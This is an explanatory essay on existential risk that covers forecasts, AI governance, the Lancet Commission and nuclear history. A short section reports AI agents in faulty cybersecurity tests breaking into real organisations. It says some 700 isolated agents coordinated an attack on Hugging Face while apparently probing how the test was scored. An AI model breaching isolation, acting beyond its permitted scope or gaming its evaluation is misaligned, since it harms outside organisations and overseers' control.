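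The differences between countries in these studies support the capacity view by suggesting that national performance matters a great deal, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that performance in advance. Laboratories and written plans are easy to count, but it is much harder to assess whether a minister will act on a laboratory's warning or whether the public will follow the minister's advice. Even the WHO Pandemic Agreement would depend on national governments to act on warnings and secure public cooperation. The findings on trust also lend some support to the coordination view, since people are more willing to stay at home if they expect their neighbours to do the same.

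Covid-19 is weaker evidence about extinction. Good government helped some countries keep deaths low, but a pathogen that could kill nearly everybody would require protection in badly governed countries too, or very effective border controls.

### When AI companies' own tests escaped

Companies can also fail to protect themselves. On 30 July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that it had set up wrongly. The faulty tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

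Earlier that month, agents built by its rival OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

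Neither company wanted this to happen. A perfect agreement between them on how fast to develop AI would not have fixed a faulty test environment, and a single company with no competitors could have made the same mistake. The companies failed at noticing problems and at execution, both of which are matters of capacity. Safer tests would also have served each company's interest, since each bears much of the embarrassment and legal risk of a break-in.

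Competition may still have contributed. A company racing a rival has less time to check its test environments and more reason to give its models difficult tasks before it knows how to contain them. But the timing of the accidents doesn't show that haste caused them. Better evidence would be a record of managers refusing engineers more time because a competitor was close, or a finding that companies under less pressure made fewer such mistakes. Rivalry would also be a much better explanation if the missing safeguard would have taken months to install rather than an afternoon, in which case carelessness is more likely. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards without waiting for a general agreement, so competition had not removed all their freedom to slow down.

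Competition can also reward companies for being careful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo benefited from its strong safety record and accidents set back Uber and Cruise. This works when customers and regulators can tell which company caused the harm, and when that company survives to learn from it or is replaced by a safer one.

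### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that society should prepare to withstand harm from AI instead of relying on keeping powerful systems out of the wrong hands. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools and learn to use them safely. This would give institutions time to adapt.

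The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to limit who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify. They doubt it can last. The knowledge of how to build such models is already widespread and the cost of matching any given model keeps falling, so enforcement would require unprecedented international coordination. Restriction could also make society more fragile, because if everyone depended on a few companies' models, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

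Their example of a better defence is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into revealing passwords. When someone asks an AI model for a persuasive email, it is hard to tell from the request whether they are a marketer or a thief. An email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it, so it is better placed to stop the message. Similarly, software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and health agencies can improve their defences against disease whether or not AI makes attacks more likely. Each institution can do much of this without asking its rivals to hold back.

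The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the timetable in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that people are already adopting AI quickly, often without waiting for their employers' approval, and that progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. Institutions that wait for clear evidence might then have too little time to respond. The group also objects to setting a danger aside as speculative, since nobody can have direct evidence of a system that does not exist yet.

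Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case on ordinary fraud and hacking, because the harm comes from many small incidents and defenders can learn from each one. Their case is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the first serious attack might be the worst. Restriction could help there even if it eventually failed, provided health agencies used the extra time to stockpile masks and vaccines.

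## How large the danger is, and why this century

Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and their case for spending would be much weaker if the true chance were ten times smaller. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can work out the odds by counting past cases. The age of our species limits how high the risk from natural dangers can be, but people have to rely on judgement to estimate the other risks.

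### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He also gave an estimate for each cause.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as lasting tyranny or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
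| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 |

If the dangers are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, or close to one in six. The total depends heavily on Ord's estimate for AI. Making that estimate ten times lower would reduce the total to just under 10%, while making his estimate for nuclear war ten times higher would add less than one percentage point.

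Ord weighed the evidence for each danger and made a judgement, without a formula. He has explained the AI figure as roughly an even chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future. His overall estimate of one in six is fairly hopeful, because it already allows for the precautions he expects people to take. Without them, he thought the risk would be about one in three.

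Toby Ord warned that each of his estimates of existential risk "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", so his one in ten for AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 forum post, called even that range surprisingly narrow and suggested that the uncertainty should perhaps span orders of magnitude. The post also noted that Ord never stated exactly which AI disasters his estimate covers. It might include both an AI that seizes power for itself and one that faithfully serves a tyrant, but alignment research would help only with the first. His estimate for unforeseen dangers also has a weakness, because nobody can examine the evidence for a danger they have not thought of.

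In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He saw no clear direction for the risks from pandemics or AI. He offered no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much.

Estimates of climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range used in scientists' projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range had left about a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C, and Ord thought much of the existential risk lay there. People had partly caused the first change by cutting emissions. The second came from learning that the danger had been smaller all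 along, so it wasn't the result of any treaty.

The nuclear changes were mostly failures of cooperation. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and its last arms treaty with the United States was due to expire in two years. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field. Ord had kept his nuclear estimate low partly because scientists knew of no way for existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

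On AI, Ord was somewhat reassured that the leading systems were now language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, rather than agents trained to win games. He expected people to turn language models into powerful agents but hoped they might hold off. People have since built such agents, and by July 2026 hundreds of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Ord also thought racing between the largest technology companies had made AI more dangerous, while governments' new interest had made it safer.

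### The 2022 tournament

One person's judgement may be eccentric, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked many people. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and 80 were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

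The Institute paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what others would forecast, because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
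| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction was six times the superforecasters', for two reasons. The experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely, and they also seemed to think a catastrophe was more likely to lead to extinction. Their figure for extinction was 30% of their figure for catastrophe, compared with 11% for the superforecasters. These are ratios of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one person believed. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists. For AI, the two ratios are closer, at 25% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters, so most of that disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

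The groups then argued for four months, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The format may be part of the reason. Participants who commented on the Institute's announcement recalled hastily written notes, teammates who were mostly anonymous, and waits of more than a week for a reply. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out.

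The groups also differed in ways that better discussions might not have changed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high odds for AI disasters also tended to give high odds for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook influenced all their answers. Those most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect roughly the same next few years, we will learn little in that time about which side is right about 2100.

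Small differences in wording can greatly change the answers to such questions. In a separate survey of the public, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who used percentages. An Institute employee thought this affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a bias a thousand times smaller would change an estimate a thousandfold, and the employee had no comparable test of the participants.

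### How the forecasts have aged

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts on the first 38 of 172 questions with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025 an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three language-model benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

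But the experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, and there they were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's views on extinction, so we can't tell from these results which group to trust about 2100.

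The AI results still give some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimates, because if powerful systems arrive sooner, people have less time to make them safe. But solving olympiad problems is very different from killing everyone, and someone who underestimated AI's progress on olympiad problems could still be right that extinction is unlikely.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does say so, the superforecasters will have underestimated AI progress again, but someone could expect such systems soon and still think they will be safe.

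### The Lancet Commission

In October 2026 a major public health report covered both extinction and obesity. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people set up by the medical journal, examined hundreds of possible threats and selected 17. It modelled how much death and disability people could avoid between 2025 and 2100 (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). It measured this in disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Two Covid-19 pandemics would cause a loss of about a billion of these years.

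Fifteen of the threats pass that mark without threatening extinction: obesity, smoking, high blood pressure, heavy drinking, poor mental health, unhealthy ageing, childhood malnutrition, low education, income inequality, air pollution, climate change, drug resistance, natural pandemics, conventional war and the collapse of health aid. The Commission gave only nuclear war followed by famine and "malicious AI" "extinction potential", both with a low probability. "Malicious AI" covers the use of AI to design biological weapons and, despite its name, the loss of control over systems that no human intended to be malicious. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century, and mirror life because nobody has made it yet.

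The Commission's AI estimates come from the tournament. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced its odds of extinction, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, to the 2022 forecasts. Its figures for catastrophe, 2.1% and 12%, are also the tournament's medians. The Commission's report shows that mainstream medicine now takes the forecasts seriously, but it adds no new evidence that they are right. Some people inside the industry give much higher figures. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

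Allowing for the probability of each threat, the Commission estimated that action could save 9.35 billion healthy years from nuclear war, 10.4 billion from malicious AI and 23.1 billion from obesity, according to The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026). The figure for obesity is larger because obesity is already harming people, while the figure for AI multiplies a huge loss by a small chance. The count also stops at 2100, so it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Those people are the main reason philosophers like Ord treat extinction as worse than other disasters.

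Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the Commission's call for "collective action between nations and within nations". The Commission argued that governments acting only for their own populations cannot solve AI risk, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. This claim rests on the dangers crossing borders, and the estimates of lost years neither support nor weaken it. The Commission's recommendations go beyond collective action. It wants governments to increase capacity by building health systems that are ready for these threats, and to advance technology by investing much more in innovation. It also proposes a permanent body to monitor the threats.

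### What 2,000 centuries can show

Evidence about natural dangers is much better. The limit that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, about 1 in 8,700 per century, is based on the survival of the whole genus *Homo*. The survival of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a looser limit. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Its chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion if the natural risk were 1% per century, but 14% if it were 0.1%.

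The argument has gaps even for natural dangers. According to the 2020 forum post on Ord's estimates, Ord did not apply it straightforwardly to natural pandemics, because air travel spreads disease faster than anything in prehistory did, while modern medicine protects people better. The argument also limits only the chance of extinction, and gives little evidence about the chance that civilisation collapses and never recovers.

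The record is even weaker evidence about the risk from new technology. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had a 2.8% chance of destroying humanity each year, we would still have a 10% chance of surviving that long, but the risk over a century would be 94%. Survival since 1945 therefore cannot by itself rule out even a very high risk from nuclear weapons, and we have no record at all for an AI more capable than its makers.

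A further problem is that nobody can observe their own extinction. Imagine one universe in which natural disasters wipe out nine in ten intelligent species within their first 200,000 years, and another in which they wipe out almost none. In both, every species that looks back over its history finds that it has always survived. If observers were certain to find this in either universe, they can't use it to work out which one they are in. This is called an observation selection effect.

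Philosophers disagree about how strongly our survival so far suggests that the danger is low. Suppose the universe is either safe, so that almost all species survive, or dangerous, so that only about one in ten does. Some argue that the safe universe would contain about ten times as many surviving species, so anyone who finds themselves alive should think it more likely. Others reject this reasoning because it favours any theory that predicts more observers, whatever else is wrong with the theory. There is less dispute if safe and dangerous planets exist side by side. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, about 1,000 safe ones and 100 dangerous ones would still have their species, so a survivor picked at random would have a 91% chance of living on a safe planet.

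Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. For example, they can estimate how often asteroids strike from the Moon's craters, which would exist even if an asteroid had killed our ancestors. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, the same as Ord's figure. The selection effect is also weaker for disasters that leave survivors. If a nuclear war had killed half of humanity in 1962, historians would still have recorded it, so the absence of such a war is some evidence about the risk, though 81 years is a short record.

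### Why this century

If Ord is right about the next hundred years and the risk stays at one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, and humanity would survive about five more centuries on average. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad used this kind of calculation to argue that if the risk stays high, the future will probably be short. This weakens a claim often made by people who think the risk is high, that reducing it is enormously valuable because the future could be so long.

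In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, and the risk per century is always *r*. If humanity survives this century, it gets this century plus an average of (1 − *r*)/*r* later ones, or 1/*r* in all. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *r*, so the gain is *r* × 1/*r*, or the value of exactly one century, whether the risk is one in six or one in a thousand. When the risk is higher, safety measures save more people now, but the future they protect is shorter by the same proportion.

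The result changes if the risk falls after this century. The table assumes a one-in-six risk this century and a lower, constant risk from then on.

| Risk in each later century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Average centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 |
| 1% | 76% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 83% | 167 |
| 0.01% | 83% | 1,667 |

Treating this century as uniquely important for the long future requires believing that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, a short dangerous period followed by a much safer one. The length of the dangerous period also matters. If the risk stayed at one in six per century for ten centuries before dropping to 0.01%, removing this century's risk would add about 324 centuries to humanity's expected future, instead of the 1,667 it would add if the risk dropped right after this century.

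One suggested reason the risk might fall is that humanity will settle other planets, so no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad doubts that this can happen soon enough. It would also help more with asteroids than with AI, which could reach Mars too. After almost any catastrophe, Earth would still be easier to live on than Mars, so shelters on Earth may be a cheaper way to protect some people.

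Risk might also fall as societies grow richer, because they may be willing to spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model produces such a fall, but it relies on a planner acting for all humanity, and Thorstad questions whether it captures dangers that come from research itself. Sagan and Ord have both hoped that wisdom will catch up with power. Thorstad's difficulty with this is that the risk would have to fall by more than 99%, from one in six to one in a thousand, and it is not obvious why wiser people would manage that, or why they would manage it within a century or two.

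Many people who worry about AI have a different reason for expecting high risk now and low risk later. They think a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from every other danger. But the system would have to be powerful enough to prevent catastrophes everywhere, remain under control, and never become a danger in anyone's hands. People who rely on this argument are therefore claiming more about AI than that it is dangerous.

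Ord's answer is existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. In his 2024 talk he said humanity might get there over decades, through shared norms, then treaties and institutions. He does not expect the risk to fall by itself, so lasting coordination is part of the reason for thinking this century is special. If the risk were one in six every century, a treaty that halved it for only one century would raise the chance of surviving ten centuries from 16% to 18%. Halving it for all ten would raise the chance to 42%.

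None of this makes a one in six risk acceptable to people alive today, who would die in a catastrophe whether or not their descendants faced the same odds. Thorstad argues against the claim that the distant future makes preventing extinction more important than nearly everything else. Someone can reject that claim and still want the government to spend more on safety.

### From danger to remedy

An estimate of the risk isn't enough to tell us what would reduce it. Ord expects humanity's response to remove about half the risk, but he did not divide that half between agreements, inventions and better institutions. Suppose the risk from AI is 10%. If a workable agreement to slow down would cut it to 4%, and the best feasible research programme only to 7%, the coordination view looks right about AI. If the results were reversed, it would look wrong. Ord's estimate, like anyone else's, is compatible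 with either case.

The size of the danger affects whether survival is humanity's greatest challenge. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction from AI amounts to 32 million deaths on average, and the AI experts' 3% amounts to 240 million. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or about 44 million by 2100 if nothing changes. So if future generations are given no weight, AI extinction ranks a little below malaria on the superforecasters' estimate and far above it on the AI experts'.

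The estimates also differ on which danger most needs attention. Ord thought existential catastrophe was about 33 times as likely from engineered pandemics as from nuclear war. The superforecasters, who were asked only about extinction, thought it was about seven times as likely from nuclear war as from engineered pathogens. If Ord is right, avoiding catastrophe depends less on the nine governments with nuclear weapons and more on whether countries can supervise laboratories and suppliers worldwide, including where the government has little power to do so.

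## What eighty years of nuclear weapons show

For decades, several governments have had the nuclear weapons to kill a large share of humanity, and none has done so. In 1946, many of the physicists who built the first bombs expected a much worse outcome unless the world brought atomic energy under common control. Their prediction has had longer to come true or fail than any other in this debate.

### One world or none

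In March 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, newly founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, published *One World or None*, a book of essays. Its contributors included Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer. Philip Morrison, who had surveyed the ruins of Hiroshima, imagined a similar bomb exploding over Manhattan and warned that in another war bombs would come by the hundred or the thousand. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz argued that other countries could build atomic bombs within a few years. Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, saw no prospect of a defence. In the Second World War, shooting down a tenth of the bombers on each raid could wear out an air force, because it had to keep coming back. The same rate of losses would be useless against atomic bombs, since one aircraft that got through could destroy a city.

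If secrecy could not last and defence could not work, only international control was left. Bostrom later reasoned similarly, by ruling out the other remedies.

A committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, concluded that inspections alone would fail to control nuclear weapons. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. The committee wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own territory would gain no great lead and other governments would have perhaps a year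 to respond.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no great power could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban the bomb and destroy existing ones first, then settle the details of control, and it wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

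Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The United States would have had to disarm before it could check on other countries, and the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while only the United States had the bomb. A different order of steps might have helped if both governments preferred mutual restraint. But Stalin had made a Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945, and he may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. In that case the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, and no authority could impose a fine.

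The scientists were right that the American monopoly would be short and that nobody would find a reliable defence, but so far they have been wrong about the choice in their title. Countries never accepted common control, yet none has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

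Arsenals are also far smaller than they were. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that they peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total for January 2026 at 12,187, a fall of about 83%. Of these, 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert.

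The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. According to the country figures in SIPRI (2026), retired warheads fell by 185 in a year, while usable ones rose by 131, including 91 more in Russia and 20 more in China. Such estimates are too rough for a rise of 131 to mean much. But SIPRI expects the long decline to reverse as dismantling slows and countries deploy new weapons faster.

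### Why nobody has used one

Deterrence is the explanation that relies least on cooperation. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 5 points to the attacker if the victim doesn't retaliate and −100 if it does, while peace is worth 0. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 100*q* on average, which is positive only when *q* is below about 4.8%. So even an unreliable threat of retaliation should be enough to deter an attack, without either side having to sign or promise anything.

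Fear can still lead a government that wants peace to attack, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. If the government expects to be attacked, and its payoff is −100 for waiting and −60 for striking first, striking first looks better. Deterrence therefore depends on leaders receiving accurate information in a crisis.

Deterrence also leaves a lot unexplained. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, though neither opponent had any. Nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on their owners, either. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI, probably had nuclear roles. Both countries then took steps to avoid escalation, and deterrence may have helped keep the fighting limited, though it did not prevent it.

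A norm against nuclear use could explain restraint towards countries that cannot retaliate in kind. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, just as one would use a bullet. An American president could hardly have said that a few decades later. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see nuclear use as morally unacceptable, not merely unwise. The public may feel less bound by the norm. In Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's survey for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), nearly 60% of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Presidents may be more cautious than the public, but the survey is a reason not to assume that the norm would survive a desperate war.

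Agreements came too late to explain the early years. The superpowers signed their first arms control treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, in 1963 and did not limit their missiles until 1972. Agreements are a more plausible explanation for the smaller arsenals. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits this declaration with helping to create the conditions for a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and a 1991 treaty that required large cuts in long-range weapons. But the Cold War was ending, so both governments had less use for the weapons. In 1991 they also made some of the deepest cuts in short-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty.

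Agreements probably helped keep the number of nuclear states down too. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to accept inspections, and the five countries that had already tested one promised to pursue disarmament. The United States also encouraged restraint. Its protection gave allies such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb of their own, and its pressure helped end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

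Coordination, broadly defined, includes norms as well as treaties, so an explanation based on either would give the coordination view some support. An explanation based on deterrence would give it much less. If the main explanation is luck, then norms, treaties and deterrence all deserve little credit.

### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow what the charges would mean, but the message apparently never reached the crew. They had lost contact with Moscow, their batteries were low, and parts of the submarine were hotter than 45°C. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the senior officer whom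 Salisbury wrote about, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet submariners have disputed parts of this account, so nobody knows how close the captain came to firing.

Individual judgement probably averted the danger on the submarine, after an attempt at coordination had failed. But Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the wider crisis by coordinating through letters and private envoys, without a treaty or any authority above them. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, while Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's military chiefs had recommended air strikes and an invasion, without knowing that Soviet forces in Cuba had about a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Khrushchev's first long letter offering a settlement took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and the next year the two governments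 set up a hotline.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from faulty equipment and involved no bargaining. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He didn't trust the new system, he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar showed none. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. But relations were terrible, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and a confident warning from Petrov would have left Soviet leaders only minutes to decide.

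In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response, and officers tracked the rocket until they could see that it wouldn't hit Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. The two countries had coordinated, but an institution had failed at the simpler job of passing on a message. This time, working equipment let officers recognise the false alarm.

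There have been many more such incidents. The Lancet Commission, as quoted by Common Dreams, counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. Counts vary with the definition, and *Too Close for Comfort* (Patricia Lewis and colleagues, 2014) describes only 13 cases of near use. Some incidents are probably missing because they were kept secret, especially by countries that publish little about their forces.

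The number of close calls doesn't show how dangerous each one was. If each of 21 independent close calls had an even chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of escaping all of them would be about one in two million. At 10% each it would be 11%, and at 1% each it would be 81%. The average close call therefore almost certainly had much less than an even chance of leading to nuclear use, but we can't tell from the record whether the dangers were serious or were minor ones that safeguards would nearly always have caught.

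### From 81 quiet years to a probability

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. It begins by treating every possible yearly chance, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely, and then adjusts for the quiet years. After *n* years without nuclear use, the estimate for the next year is

1/(*n* + 2).

With *n* = 81, this gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. Another statistical shortcut, dividing three by the number of years, gives the highest annual rate reasonably compatible with such a record. Here that is about 3.7%, though much lower rates are also compatible with the record.

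| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of use by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 94% |
| 1.2% | 38% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.7% |

The 59% figure assumes we know that the yearly chance is 1.2%. Because we don't, Laplace's full method averages over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that make a long period without nuclear use likely. The chance of reaching 2100 without nuclear use is then 82/156, so the chance of use is about 47%.

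Both figures depend on Laplace's starting assumption that, before any evidence, a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 0.1%. Someone who already had good reason to think the chance was 0.1% or lower would learn little from 81 quiet years, because they would have expected them. Counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use would roughly double Laplace's estimate, to 2.4%. Leaving it out is a reasonable choice, since Japan could not retaliate and nobody had yet seen what the bomb did to a city. The true chance has also changed from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, even allowing for that year's Norwegian rocket incident.

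All these figures are for the use of at least one nuclear weapon in war, which might mean a single explosion on a battlefield. Extinction would require far more. Suppose the chance of use by 2100 is 59%, the chance that such use leads to all-out war is 10%, and the chance that all-out war kills everyone is 1%. The chance of extinction is then about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The 10% and 1% figures are invented, but the example shows that someone can think nuclear use this century is more likely than not and still think extinction from it very unlikely.

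### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, though both sides said they were still observing the limits. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China.

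The American objection has some force. A senior US official, quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, since it left out China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Two rivals can agree on equal arsenals, but if each of three insists on matching the other two combined, no numbers above zero satisfy them all. But deterrence only requires that enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate, not that a country match its rivals. China replies that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. It has about 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one.

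No binding limits have replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, repeated the Reagan–Gorbachev declaration and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations were planned yet, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026).

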